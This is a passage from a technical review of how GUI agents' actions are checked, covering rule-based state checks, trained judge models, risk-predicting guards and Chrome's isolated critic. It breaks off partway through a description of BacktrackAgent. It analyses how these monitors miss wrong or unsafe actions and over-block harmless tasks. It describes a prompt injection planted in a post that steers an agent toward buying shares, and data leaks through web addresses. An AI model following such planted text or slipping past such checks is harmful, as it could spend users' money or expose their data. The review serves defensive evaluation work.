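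The other, more serious gap is that the agent itself decides which actions to mark as critical. If it taps a payment button without marking the tap as critical, only the lenient check applies, and a second attempt will go through. Developers could close this gap by marking such buttons in the app's code.

### Apps that do not cooperate

Developers must define each state and attach a report to each button that changes it. Lee and colleagues estimate 5 to 10 lines of code per state, but elsewhere they estimate about 10 lines per app. The restaurant example alone uses three states, which would take 15 to 30 lines at the per-state rate. Developers also have to choose how detailed the states should be, since too much detail blocks valid actions and too little lets errors through. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with fine detail and removing whatever blocks valid actions.

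The commercial apps in the evaluation had none of this code. The team didn't have the apps' source code, so they annotated the screens by hand with the states and the changes each action would cause. The results therefore depend on accurate state reports and don't measure how well ordinary developers would write them.

The team suggests two ways to reduce the work. Many apps already use frameworks that track state, such as React Native, Jetpack Compose and SwiftUI, and VeriSafe Agent could connect to those. This would save willing developers effort but wouldn't cover apps whose owners refuse to take part. Alternatively, a model could infer the states from the screen. That could work on any app, but the team warns that it would bring back the model errors the system is meant to avoid.

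Later systems mostly take the second route. In *StructAgent* (2026), a model reads the instruction and the first screen and writes a short list of required outcomes. The agent can't declare the task done until it has verified all of them. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) turns the visible state of several apps into variables that the user can edit, including values that the agent must leave alone. A separate verifier then checks new observations of the screen against these constraints. Neither approach needs the app's code. However, a screen shows a change only after it has happened, so neither can replace VeriSafe Agent's check before a payment.

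App-specific rules also need upkeep. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which uses rules to grade agents, notes that rules tied to an element's place in the interface tree break when the layout changes, while checks on the app's internal state need code for each app. *ActionEngine* (2026) automates part of this work. It explores an app in advance, stores a map of its states and actions, and uses a vision model to repair the map when an action fails, though a failure that produces no error may never trigger the repair. On Reddit tasks from the WebArena benchmark, it succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the best vision-only agent.

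### Expected effects instead of user conditions

*SenseAct*, a 2026 paper, avoids the translation problem by testing only whether each action produced the expected change. It describes each action as a typed operation on an interface element, together with the change that should follow. After the action runs, a program checks the interface tree for that change, and the system calls a vision-language model only if the change is missing. This reduced model calls by 14.49 percent on the DroidTask benchmark and 30.55 percent on AndroidLab, with higher success rates on both.

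SenseAct derives the expected change from the action, not from the user's instruction, so a working tap on the extra-large cup would pass even if the user had asked for a different size. VeriSafe Agent would catch this error if its translation of the instruction included the size. However, SenseAct needs no help from the app's developers to detect a tap that had no effect, as long as the app exposes a usable interface tree.

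Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) also drop that requirement in *Don't Act Blindly*. Their model predicts the effect of each action, then checks whether that effect appears on the next screen. This also works in apps that draw their contents as a picture, but the result again depends on a model.

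## Models trained to judge whether an action advances the task

A judge is usually a vision-language model, which reads pictures as well as text, so it can compare the screen and the proposed action with what the user asked for. It needs no schema or help from an app's developers. But its verdicts are predictions, and on OS-Critic Bench, a set of human-labeled actions, the best models tested get about one in three wrong.

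### What a judge reads and what it returns

OS-Oracle, which Wu and colleagues presented in December 2025, has a typical design. Its judge reads the user's goal g, a record m of the earlier steps, the current screenshot o and the proposed action a. It returns a reason r and a verdict j:

(r, j) = judge(g, m, o, a), where j is yes or no.

In the coffee example, g is the request for one large coffee, m lists the taps that opened the app and the coffee page, and o shows the medium cup selected. The action a may be only a click at a pair of coordinates, so the judge has to work out which cup is there. If it is the extra-large cup, the judge should give the mismatch with the request as its reason and answer no. The prompt also lists the types of action the agent can take and ends with a yes-or-no question about whether the action contributes to completing the task.

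Other judges return a score. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA*, trained a judge that writes a single word, "correct" or "wrong", and used the probability the model gives that word as the score. A developer can then set a threshold, and could require a higher score for a payment than for a scroll.

Scores can also be used to rank several candidate actions. In GAIA, the agent proposes eight actions, the judge scores each one, and the software runs the highest-scoring action among those the judge calls correct. With this method, the agent UI-TARS 1.5 matched the recorded action on 47.8 percent of steps in GUI-Odyssey, a dataset of recorded phone tasks, up from 32.9 percent. If the judge calls all eight actions wrong, the software runs the first one anyway, so the judge never stops the agent from acting.

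A judge can also compare two actions directly and pick the better one. Wu and colleagues rejected this design because the judge has to pick one even when both are useless, such as selecting a medium or an extra-large cup for a customer who wants a large. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* raises a related objection to scores without written reasons. When every candidate action is bad, the agent can't learn from low scores what to try next, but it might from a written reason.

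### Prompting a general model or training a small one

The simplest way to build a judge is to prompt an existing general model. This takes no training data, and the judge improves whenever its developer switches to a better model. However, the wording of the prompt can greatly change the verdicts. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare two standard prompts on steps from recorded runs. With the first, GPT-5 rejected 8 percent of the good steps and accepted 38 percent of the bad ones. With the second, it rejected 35 percent of the good steps and accepted 14 percent of the bad ones. Overall accuracy was similar, at 78 and 75 percent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice that the second prompt made the judge much stricter.

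The alternative is to train a small model to judge actions. It costs less to run, and developers can attach it to different agents without retraining the agents. It can also learn the mistakes that GUI agents typically make, if someone collects enough examples of wrong actions.

### Where the wrong examples come from

Examples of wrong actions are hard to collect. Most public recordings of GUI tasks are of experts, so nearly every step is correct. Agents' own runs contain plenty of mistakes, but the outcome of a run doesn't show which steps were wrong, because a successful run can include useless steps and a failed one can consist mostly of good steps.

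Wu and colleagues therefore start with correct steps and turn them into wrong ones. Their software imitates four kinds of error:

- **Operation failure.** The agent overlooks a small change on the screen, or fails to notice that nothing changed. To imitate this, the software inserts a typing action before the click that activates the text field, repeats a click that has already worked, or adds a scroll when the page is already at its end.
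- **Failure to recover.** The agent lands on an unexpected screen and carries on. The software takes a step from another recording with a similar-looking screen and splices in what followed there. It then treats every action except going back as wrong.
- **Mistimed ending.** The software adds needless steps after a finished task, or cuts a task short and has the agent declare it done.
- **Wrong element.** The software detects the buttons and fields on the screen and moves the click to a wrong one. It divides the screen into four parts and picks at most one element from each, so that the wrong clicks are spread out.

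Choosing the extra-large cup belongs to the last group. Typing a drink's name before tapping the search box belongs to the first.

GPT-4o then writes a reason for each label. For wrong actions, the prompt includes the type of error and its cause. The team discards any sample on which GPT-4o's verdict contradicts the label, though this is probably a weak test, since the prompt already describes the error. The final set has about 310,000 samples from seven datasets, with 162,760 correct actions and 150,667 wrong ones. About 58 percent of the samples come from phones, 23 percent from desktops and 19 percent from the web.

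Manufactured errors worked better than errors that GPT-4o found by itself. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, on 50,000 correct and 50,000 wrong actions. Its accuracy on OS-Critic Bench rose from 58.3 to 60.0 percent with manufactured errors but fell to 55.4 percent with the errors GPT-4o had labeled, probably because many of those labels were wrong. However, manufactured errors have limited variety. None of the four recipes changes the text an agent types, for example, so the judge gets no direct practice at catching an order for 2 coffees instead of 1.

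Three other trained judges get their examples in different ways:

- GUI-Critic-R1 comes from Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose paper shares its main title, *Look Before You Leap*, with Althoubi's. The judge's training set has about 11,000 samples, all from phones.
- GAIA uses real mistakes. Two versions of UI-TARS propose actions on recorded tasks, and software labels each proposal by comparing it with the recorded step. The first round produced about 270,000 samples. A second round added about 81,000 more, which the team collected while the first judge was guiding the agents.
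- HIVIG-critic, the judge in the *History-Aware* paper of June 2026, learned from 16,000 correct actions and 16,000 altered ones. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, rewrote each correct action as a plausible mistake, choosing from 12 types. They include ignoring a condition in the request, scrolling in the wrong direction and acting before the page has loaded.

### When several actions are right

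An agent can take a good step that differs from the recorded one, and GAIA's labels don't allow for this. Its software counts typed text as correct only if it matches the recorded text, and a swipe only if it goes in the recorded direction. Wang and colleagues describe a failure of their own judge that involved a choice between a Back icon on the screen and the phone's own Back function, where the benchmark accepted only one even though both lead to the same place.

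Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 80 good and 20 wrong, and 15 of the good ones differ from the recording. Labeling actions by whether they match the recording marks all 35 differing actions as wrong, so the agent's measured accuracy is 65 percent instead of 80. A perfect judge flags only the 20 real errors, so against these labels it scores 85 percent accuracy and 57 percent recall. A judge trained on the same labels learns to reject good actions that differ from the recording.

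Matching can also label wrong actions as correct. GAIA counts a click as a match if it lands within 14 percent of the screen's size from the recorded point. On a screen 1,000 pixels across, that is 140 pixels, which may be enough to reach the next button. If the cups are close together, a tap on the extra-large cup could count as a correct tap on the large one.

Wang and colleagues report that their judge is 83.2 percent accurate, or 83.6 percent after the second round. Because those figures measure agreement with recordings, they can't be compared with scores on human-labeled actions.

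Manufactured errors have the same problem in a milder form. OS-Oracle treats going back as the only right action after an unexpected screen, but other actions, such as closing a pop-up, could also be right. For HIVIG-critic, three of the paper's authors reviewed 50 pairs of recorded and altered actions without knowing which was which. Their majority choice agreed with the label in 72.3 percent of cases. Some of the disagreement is surely human error, but some of the altered actions were probably acceptable. The team also had a model filter out doubtful examples, and the human majority agreed with that model's choices in 76.6 percent of cases.

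Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem in OS-Critic Bench by having human experts judge each action on its merits. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed one action for each of 738 recorded screens, and the experts decided whether it advanced the task. The set contains 438 phone, 152 desktop and 148 web actions, about half of them wrong. Human labeling is slow, which helps explain why the test set is so much smaller than the training set of 310,000 actions.

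### Training the reason and the verdict

Wu and colleagues trained their judge, OS-Oracle-7B, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reasons and verdicts in the training set. For an input x, the training minimizes

−log P(r | x) − log P(j | x, r).

The second term makes the verdict depend on the reason as well as the input. One pass through the data raised accuracy on OS-Critic Bench from 58.3 to 63.1 percent.

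The second stage is reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards for that group more likely. The team used groups of 16 and went through the data three times.

With ordinary GRPO, the judge's reason and verdict sometimes contradicted each other. In one example, the user wanted to record an audio clip, and the agent proposed to click "Get started" on the recording app's welcome screen. The judge wrote that the click did not help and that the agent should go back, but its verdict was yes. The verdict was right, so the reason would have misled an agent that followed it.

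The team therefore added a small reward for consistency:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × consistency.

Each term is 1 or 0. To measure consistency, software counts approving words such as "valid" and disapproving words such as "incorrect" in the reason, then checks whether the balance agrees with the verdict. If the counts are equal, another model, Qwen3-8B, reads the reason and decides. A correct verdict with a contradictory reason scores 0.95, and a wrong verdict with a matching reason scores 0.10, if both have the right format.

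In a direct comparison, the extra reward raised consistency from 90.5 to 99.6 percent. Accuracy fell from 66.1 to 65.3 percent, a difference of six verdicts on the benchmark. The consistency gain may be overstated, because the team measured it with the same word-counting method that the model had been trained to satisfy. A consistent explanation can also be false, but the reward still helps an agent that reads the explanation before trying again.

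GUI-Critic-R1 also uses a form of GRPO, with an added reward for the suggestions it gives the agent. Wang and colleagues instead trained a judge that answers in one word, without giving a reason. It reached 83.2 percent accuracy, compared with 70.8 percent for a version that reasoned first. They conclude that intuitive judgment works better here, but they trained the one-word judge on about 270,000 samples and the reasoning version on 30,000, so the difference in training data could explain some or all of the gap.

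In its reasoning, HIVIG-critic always first identifies what lies under a marker at the click's coordinates, then predicts what the click will change, and then compares that change with the goal. During training, its developers hid the agent's stated intention in 30 percent of the samples so that the model couldn't approve an action just because the intention sounded sensible. The model also keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved. GUI-Critic-R1 has no such record, and in one run it approved a misplaced click that the agent then repeated.

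### What the benchmark scores imply about missed errors

OS-Critic Bench reports accuracy and F1. It counts good actions as positive, so a judge raises its F1 mainly by approving them. If half the actions in a set are good, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 50 percent and an F1 of 67 percent. An F1 of about 70 percent on such a set is therefore only slightly better than approving everything.

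The two published scores are enough to estimate the errors that matter for screening. If A is accuracy, F is F1 and g is the share of good actions in the test set, the share of all actions that are good and approved is

t = F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F)).

The false block rate is then 1 − t/g, and the recall on wrong actions is (A − t)/(1 − g). The last two columns below use g = 0.517, the value implied by HIVIG-critic's published figures. An exact one-to-one split would change most estimates by one to three points.

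| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | False block rate (estimate) | Recall on wrong actions (estimate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 67.9% | 35% | 71% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 72.8% | 17% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 70.2% | 26% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 67.0% | 35% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 67.4% | 25% | 48% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 68.8% | 14% | 31% |
| HIVIG-critic | 59.3% | 71.4% | 2% | 18% |
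| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 66.2% | 21% | 36% |

GPT-5 and OS-Oracle-7B are almost equally accurate but make different errors. GPT-5 catches more of the wrong actions, while OS-Oracle-7B blocks half as many good ones as GPT-5. GUI-Critic-R1 is slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on, but it catches fewer wrong actions. Its training seems to have made it approve more actions without making it much better at telling good actions from bad.

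HIVIG-critic rejects only 1.9 percent of good actions, and 89.7 percent of its flags are right, but these figures and its published accuracy imply that it misses about 82 percent of wrong actions. It rejected about 7 of 380 good actions, flagged about 63 of 356 wrong ones and let the other 293 through. The HIVIG team describes the judge as a conservative filter that avoids disturbing an agent on the right path. That is a reasonable aim when mistakes are easy to undo, but a judge like this can't be the only protection against a wrong payment.

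The benchmark also has a far higher share of wrong actions than an agent would normally propose. If one action in ten is wrong, as in the first section's example, only about a quarter of OS-Oracle-7B's flags would be right, and about half of HIVIG-critic's. Among the actions that run, OS-Oracle-7B would reduce the share that are wrong from 10 percent to about 6 percent, and HIVIG-critic to about 8.5 percent. GPT-5 would reduce it to below 5 percent, but would block about a third of the good actions to do so.

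OS-Oracle-7B has an advantage over HIVIG-critic in this comparison because most of the benchmark comes from the same collections as its training data, though from parts set aside for testing. On web tasks, which make up the smallest part of OS-Oracle's training set, HIVIG-critic is more accurate, at 65.5 percent against 62.2 percent. The general models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

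### Unrelated actions and unsafe actions

A yes-or-no judge treats a harmless detour and a dangerous mistake alike. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, separate them with three labels:

- An **allowed** action is an appropriate next step in the task.
- An **unrelated** action doesn't help with the task but creates no material risk, such as looking up the coffee shop's opening hours.
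- An **unsafe** action could have a serious effect that the task doesn't require, such as destroying data, exposing private information or weakening security. If an action is both unrelated and unsafe, it counts as unsafe.

An action can advance the task and still be unsafe. In one OSGuard task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser whose history also includes other sites. Deleting the whole history does what the user asked, but it also erases records the user never mentioned. A judge that checks only for progress could easily approve it.

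The benchmark has 324 human-labeled actions: 80 allowed, 116 unrelated and 128 unsafe. The judge receives the instruction, a screenshot, the interface tree and the proposed action. Gemini 3 Pro Preview labeled 79.9 percent of the actions correctly, GPT 5.1 63.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2 percent. GPT 5.1 labeled only 37 percent of the unrelated actions correctly.

A guard blocks both "unrelated" and "unsafe" actions, so confusing the two labels is a less serious error. Judging by its precision and F1 on allowed actions, Gemini let through about 10 percent of the actions it should have blocked and blocked only a few percent of the allowed ones. These results are far better than any on OS-Critic Bench, but the bad actions are also easier to spot. Most of the unrelated and unsafe actions come from a model that the researchers told to start a different task from the same screen, and such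 an action is usually more obvious than a wrong cup size.

Gemini did much worse on subtler cases. It correctly labeled only half of 58 actions from tasks like the YouTube one, in which the researchers had added something to the computer that the agent should leave alone. It labeled all 49 ordinary task steps correctly, but all were allowed actions, so that score shows only that it avoided false alarms. When Gemini screened an agent's actions in 45 tasks with these added traps, the number of tasks that ended with unsafe side effects fell only from 17 to 15.

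### Why judges make mistakes

Many judges approve too readily. ScaleCUA-32B, a model trained to operate computers, flagged only about 15 percent of the wrong actions on OS-Critic Bench, by the same calculation as in the table. Being able to carry out GUI tasks evidently doesn't make a model good at checking them. One likely cause of this bias is reliance on the agent's stated intention, which led GUI-Critic-R1 to approve the misplaced "Sales" click. Some judges are instead too quick to reject good actions, such as SE-WSM-7B, which was trained to grade agents' runs and rejected about 90 percent of the good actions on the same benchmark.

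Shang and colleagues looked more closely at why a judge goes wrong. They built theirs on Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on CUARewardBench, the benchmark of good and bad steps from the first section. It was right 81.3 percent of the time. By the published rates, it approved about 43 of the 164 bad steps and rejected about 22 of the 182 good ones, so it too leaned toward approval. The team sorted 63 of its errors by cause:

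| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missing knowledge of the application | 26 | 41% |
| Misread screen or interaction | 14 | 22% |
| Ignored condition in the instruction | 12 | 19% |
| Overrated contribution of a group of steps | 11 | 17% |

Missing knowledge means the judge doesn't know which menu, setting or syntax the task requires. In one case, it expected the agent to use a browser's password manager when the task required the cookie settings. In another, it was wrong about which symbol refers to another sheet in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. A judge with such a gap can confidently approve a wrong step or reject a right one. Some systems give the judge a tutorial for the application, but the HIVIG paper notes that tutorials are rarely available for proprietary software.

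Errors in reading the screen often involve small details. When checking whether the agent was opening the latest of several emails, the judge took 3/1/2024 to be later than 12/1/2024. HIVIG-critic made a similar mistake when the user asked for a red circle in a drawing program and the agent picked dark red. Ordinary software that reads the two dates from text and compares them as dates wouldn't make the first mistake, so a rule is the better choice wherever the app exposes the values.

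A judge can ignore a condition in the instruction, such as a number, a time range or "on sale", and approve a step without checking whether the condition is met. Wu and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o. The user wanted a calendar event at 17:00, the time picker showed 18:00, and the agent proposed to press OK. GPT-4o approved, reasoning that the agent had selected a specific time and that confirming it was the next step, but it didn't mention which time was selected. OS-Oracle-7B noticed the difference and rejected the click. A condition of the kind VeriSafe Agent writes would also have caught the error if the app reported the selected time.

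The last cause partly reflects how Shang and colleagues built their judge, which divides a run into groups of steps that share a subgoal, then scores both the step and the group. In one error, the agent resized a single layer when the user wanted to resize the whole image. The steps worked and served their subgoal, but the subgoal was wrong. A judge without such groups could make the same mistake if it checked only whether a step follows sensibly from the one before.

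The judge in this analysis was given the whole finished run, including the screens that followed each step. A judge that has to decide before the action runs doesn't have those screens, so gaps in its knowledge of the application are probably an even bigger problem.

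## What a judge can know before the action runs

A judge can't take back a payment once it has gone through, so it has to decide beforehand by predicting the result. Lee and colleagues call this the forward assessment problem and consider it at least as hard as choosing the action. The judge must then decide whether the predicted effect serves the user's goal.

Their comparison of two GPT-4o judges partly supports this. The judge that could not see the next screen had only a slightly higher miss rate, but its false block rate was more than three times as high. In some cases, a judge called an action wrong but accepted it when the agent proposed it again.

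### When the effect is easy to foresee

The argument doesn't hold for every action. The agent has to choose from about ten possible actions on the coffee screen, and from hundreds on a busy web page, while the judge has to consider only the action the agent chose. If the user wants a large coffee and the agent is about to click a button labeled "Extra-large", the judge can tell from the label what the click will do and only has to compare two sizes.

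Prediction is harder when the label is vague. A "Continue" button might open another form or charge the card. Sometimes the screen doesn't contain enough information to predict the result, for example when it depends on a reply from a server. VeriSafe Agent makes an exception for such cases and lets app developers report the new state after the action instead of before it.

Narrow questions are also easier to answer in advance. Althoubi tested this on 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed tools. Two checks tested only whether the shell could parse the command and whether the named program existed. They caught every error of those two kinds and blocked no valid commands. These errors made up half of the invalid commands, but only because the test contained four kinds of error in equal numbers. A third check looked up each command's options in the tool's help text. It raised the share of invalid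 commands caught to 95.8 percent but blocked 10 percent of the valid ones, always because the software had failed to extract a real option from that text.

How an agent writes an action affects how much a check can find out before the action runs. In Althoubi's test, edits that gave only line numbers silently corrupted 99.1 percent of files that had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace corrupted none, provided the software refused any edit whose quoted text was missing or appeared more than once. Similarly, a click that names its target is easier to check than one that gives only coordinates.

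*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models foresee the consequences of web actions. People labeled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk (such as adding an item to a cart) or high-risk (such as posting a public review). The leading models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, got less than 60 percent of the labels right.

Training the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this data raised its accuracy from 37 to 80 percent and its recall on high-risk actions from 20 to 76 percent. A model could therefore learn much of what made the task difficult, such as what typical buttons do and where the boundaries between labels lie. But training could not remove all of the difficulty, because the human annotators occasionally had to run an action to find out how risky it was.

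### Predicting the next screen

Some judges write out a prediction before they give a verdict, using a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action. In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 148,000 examples to describe the next phone screen in words and assess its risk. Generating an image of the screen would take far more computation, and safety depends on where a tap leads, such as to a payment page, rather than on what the page looks like.

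SeerGuard works in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful requests, such as forwarding all verification codes to another number.
2. For each action the agent proposes, the model receives the task, the current screenshot and the action.
3. It fills in four fields in a fixed order: a summary of the screen and anything risky on it, the predicted consequence of the action, an assessment of the risk, and a verdict of safe or unsafe.
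4. If the verdict is safe, the phone executes the action. If it is unsafe, the whole task ends.

In one test, the user asks the agent to check the latest post in an app called PhotoNote. The post contains an instruction to buy 100 NVIDIA shares. This is a prompt injection, text planted to redirect an agent that reads it. The agent then proposes to open a stock trading app. SeerGuard's model attributes the instruction to the post rather than the user, predicts a possible financial loss and returns "unsafe". The same Qwen model without the extra training approves the action.

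SeerGuard judges whether an action is risky, not whether it advances the task, and the two judgments can conflict. In one of its training examples, the user wants to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon and the agent proposes to tap the checkout button. The predicted consequence is that the payment page opens, and the tap is labeled "unsafe" as an unauthorized financial transaction. But the user asked for the purchase, and opening the payment page doesn't spend any money, so a judge of progress should approve the tap. Conversely, SeerGuard would probably approve a tap on the extra-large cup, which is wrong but harmless.

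Yu and colleagues tested the system on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. In 136 of the high-risk tasks, the instruction looks harmless and the danger appears only on the screen. The paper combines two kinds of error into one score:

risk cost = αH + (1 − α)L.

Here H is the share of high-risk tasks the agent completes, L is the share of low-risk tasks it refuses, and α sets how heavily H counts. The paper reports the score for several values of α, which is enough to solve for H and L. Applying the same method to a second score gives the share of low-risk tasks the agent completes.

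| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, alone → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions, but it also led the agents to refuse roughly a fifth of the harmless tasks. Ending the task at the first "unsafe" verdict makes this worse, because even rare false alarms add up over a long task.

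Nearly all the protection came from checking actions. The Qwen agent completed 38 percent of the high-risk tasks when the guard screened only instructions, and 13 percent when it checked only actions. The special training mostly reduced false alarms. When the untrained Qwen model did both checks, the agent completed 14 percent of the high-risk tasks, almost the same as with the trained model, but refused 29 percent of the low-risk tasks instead of 17 percent. *SafePred* (2026), on a similar guard for desktop agents, also found that untrained open-weight models predict outcomes poorly and often mark reasonable exploration as high-risk.

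The predictions are often wrong. On a set of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, SeerGuard's model answered 76.2 percent correctly, GPT-5.1 72.7 percent and people 83.2 percent. Since people got about one in six wrong, the current screen probably often lacks the information needed to answer.

A judge can still make errors when it has more evidence. In a separate test, SeerGuard's model examined 204 complete recorded runs. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 81 of the 102 unsafe runs, but also 41 of the 102 safe ones.

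### How much the prediction contributes

A guard of this kind can make an agent safer by interrupting it, even if the guard's predictions are useless. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave four agents, including Gemini-3.7-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra, a guard that predicted the consequences of each action and blocked those it considered unsafe. On a benchmark of digital office work, the agents' safety scores rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell for three of the four, by up to 8 points, and the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens.

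The team then tampered with the guard's feedback to one agent, Qwen3.5-27B:

| Feedback from the guard | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---:|---:|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result from a test copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted predictions gave the highest safety score because the agent got almost nothing done with them and so had few chances to break a rule. A higher safety score alone therefore doesn't show that a judge predicted anything correctly. The uninverted predictions did have some value, since the agent completed much more of its work with them than with irrelevant text.

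In the last row, the guard ran each action in a separate copy of the environment, so its feedback described the action's actual effect. The safety score was about the same as when the guard relied on predictions, because knowing exactly what one action does didn't prevent violations later in the run. Those later violations are also harder to predict. Several models' recall dropped sharply when they had to look beyond the current action.

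### Waiting for the result

Qian recommends checking after execution because the verdict then doesn't depend on how well a model predicts the next screen. VisCritic, the judge in that paper, passes the screenshots from before and after the action through the same image encoder and subtracts one result from the other, giving the most weight to the regions that changed most. It uses this difference, the action and the task to estimate whether the action succeeded, how far it advanced the task, and what type of error occurred, such as a click that did nothing or hit the wrong target. In the paper's opening example, an agent that means to click "Order" hits "Share" instead, and the unexpected pop-up reveals the mistake.

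Judging after execution has a modest measured advantage over judging beforehand. Qian ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL on four benchmarks. Its average success rate was 27.2 percent alone, 31.0 percent with GUI-Critic-R1, which judges before execution, and 32.6 percent with VisCritic. On desktop tasks, GUI-Critic-R1 was slightly ahead. In another test, removing the check after execution lowered the success rate of the agent ShowUI from 24.8 to 21.4 percent, but the test had only 34 tasks, so the difference is about one task.

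A judge that sees the result can still miss what changed. Qian lists small text changes, such as a counter going from 3 to 4, as a weakness of VisCritic, so it could overlook a second cup of coffee in the cart. Animations and advertisements can cause the opposite error, because they change the screen independently of the action.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* uses one judge before the action runs and another afterward. The first, called the progress critic, takes the task, the history, the current screen and the proposed action as input, and classifies whether the action is feasible and likely to help. The second, called the action critic, takes the screens from before and after the action and classifies whether the action had the expected result. On 200 steps, the progress critic's output matched human experts' judgments 88.7 percent of the time, and the action critic's output matched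 them 90.6 percent of the time.

The two-percentage-point difference does not measure the value of seeing the result, because the critics judge different things. If the user wants a large cup but the agent taps the extra-large one and the app selects it, the action critic, which never receives the user's request, should approve because the tap worked. The progress critic should reject the same tap. If the agent instead aims for the large cup and misses, the progress critic may approve because the plan is sensible, while the action critic can see that the wrong cup is selected.

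The human labels differed too. For the progress critic, the experts judged whether the action was a reasonable plan given the history and the current screen. The 88.7 percent therefore measures agreement with human expectations, not with what happened next. The team also used both critics to filter training data, where a wrong verdict affects one training example rather than causing a wrong payment.

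Waiting for one more screen may not reveal a mistake anyway. The same team had annotators mark when each mistake in 300 failed runs first became recognizable, and many took several steps to surface. In one run, the user wanted a report saved on the desktop, but the agent gave a file name without a folder, so the report went to the home folder. A judge could have noticed before the command ran that it named no folder. The next screen would have added little, because the command itself worked.

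### Withholding evidence on purpose

More evidence can help the judge, but reading the screen also exposes it to prompt injection, because an attacker's text there can mislead the judge as well as the agent. Google's Chrome browser therefore shows its judge only metadata about each action and no unfiltered web content. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes this judge, the User Alignment Critic, as a separate model built with Gemini. It checks each action after the agent has planned it and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the agent gets feedback and plans again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

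The critic has less context as a result, which Parker considers acceptable because it only has to approve or reject. That context is often enough to catch a hijacked agent. In the PhotoNote example, the user asked to read a post and the agent proposes to open a trading app, a mismatch that is obvious without the post. An ordinary mistake can be harder to catch. If the agent proposes to click "Add to cart" while the extra-large cup is still selected on the page, the action fits the request, and the critic can't detect the error without seeing the page.

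Parker says that web content can't poison the isolated critic directly, but the agent that proposes the action has read the page. An attacker could still try to steer that agent toward an action that looks consistent with the user's goal, such as buying the right product from the wrong seller.

Chrome therefore combines the critic with fixed rules about where the agent can go. The rules apply to origins, which identify a website by its protocol, domain name and port. In the full design, the browser keeps two lists for each task: origins the agent can read, and origins where it can also click and type. The first version tracked only the second list. The browser enforces the limits, but a model decides what goes on the lists. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a variant of the critic judges whether that origin is relevant to the task, so the limits are only as reliable as that judgment.

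Two other rules don't depend on a model's verdict:

- **Web addresses.** A hijacked agent could leak private data by adding it to the end of a web address and then opening that address. A deterministic check restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.
- **Sensitive sites.** Chrome compares the destination with a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and asks the user before the agent goes there.

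The agent also needs the user's confirmation before Chrome signs in with a saved password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and ask for permission or let the user take the last step. Recognizing such an action can require a model, so this protection, unlike a list of sites, can fail because a model misjudges the action.

Google hasn't published how often the critic blocks good actions or misses bad ones. Parker's post gives no error rates. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) confirms that the critic is part of Chrome's auto browse feature and still sees only metadata, but it gives no error rates either.

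Developers can also withhold the agent's own reasoning to protect the judge from persuasive explanations, like the one that led GUI-Critic-R1 to approve the misplaced "Sales" click. In *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026), a judge that reviews finished runs receives the instruction, the screenshots and the list of actions, but never the agent's thoughts or plans. Unlike Chrome's critic, this judge reads everything on the screen, so it is still exposed to text that an attacker has put there.

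## Both checks in one agent: the BacktrackAgent measurements

BacktrackAgent, a system that operates phone apps, uses both a rule-based check and a judge, and its developers measured its performance with each one switched off. This shows how much each check adds to an agent that already has the other, which tests of a rule or a judge on its own don't show. Wu and colleagues at Xiaomi, a different team from the one behind OS-Oracle, published it in May 2025. The agent and its judge both use Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model that is much less capable than the models of late 2026.

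### How the agent checks and retries a step

BacktrackAgent has four components, which the paper calls the generator, verifier, judger and reflector. Each step works as follows:

1. The **generator** proposes an action. It receives the task, the earlier actions, the current page and a list of every action available on that page.
2. The software determines which page the action leads to.
3. The **verifier** applies two rules. The action must be a click, a scroll, a text input or a declaration that the task is complete, and its target and parameters must have the right format. The page must also change, unless the agent has declared the task complete.
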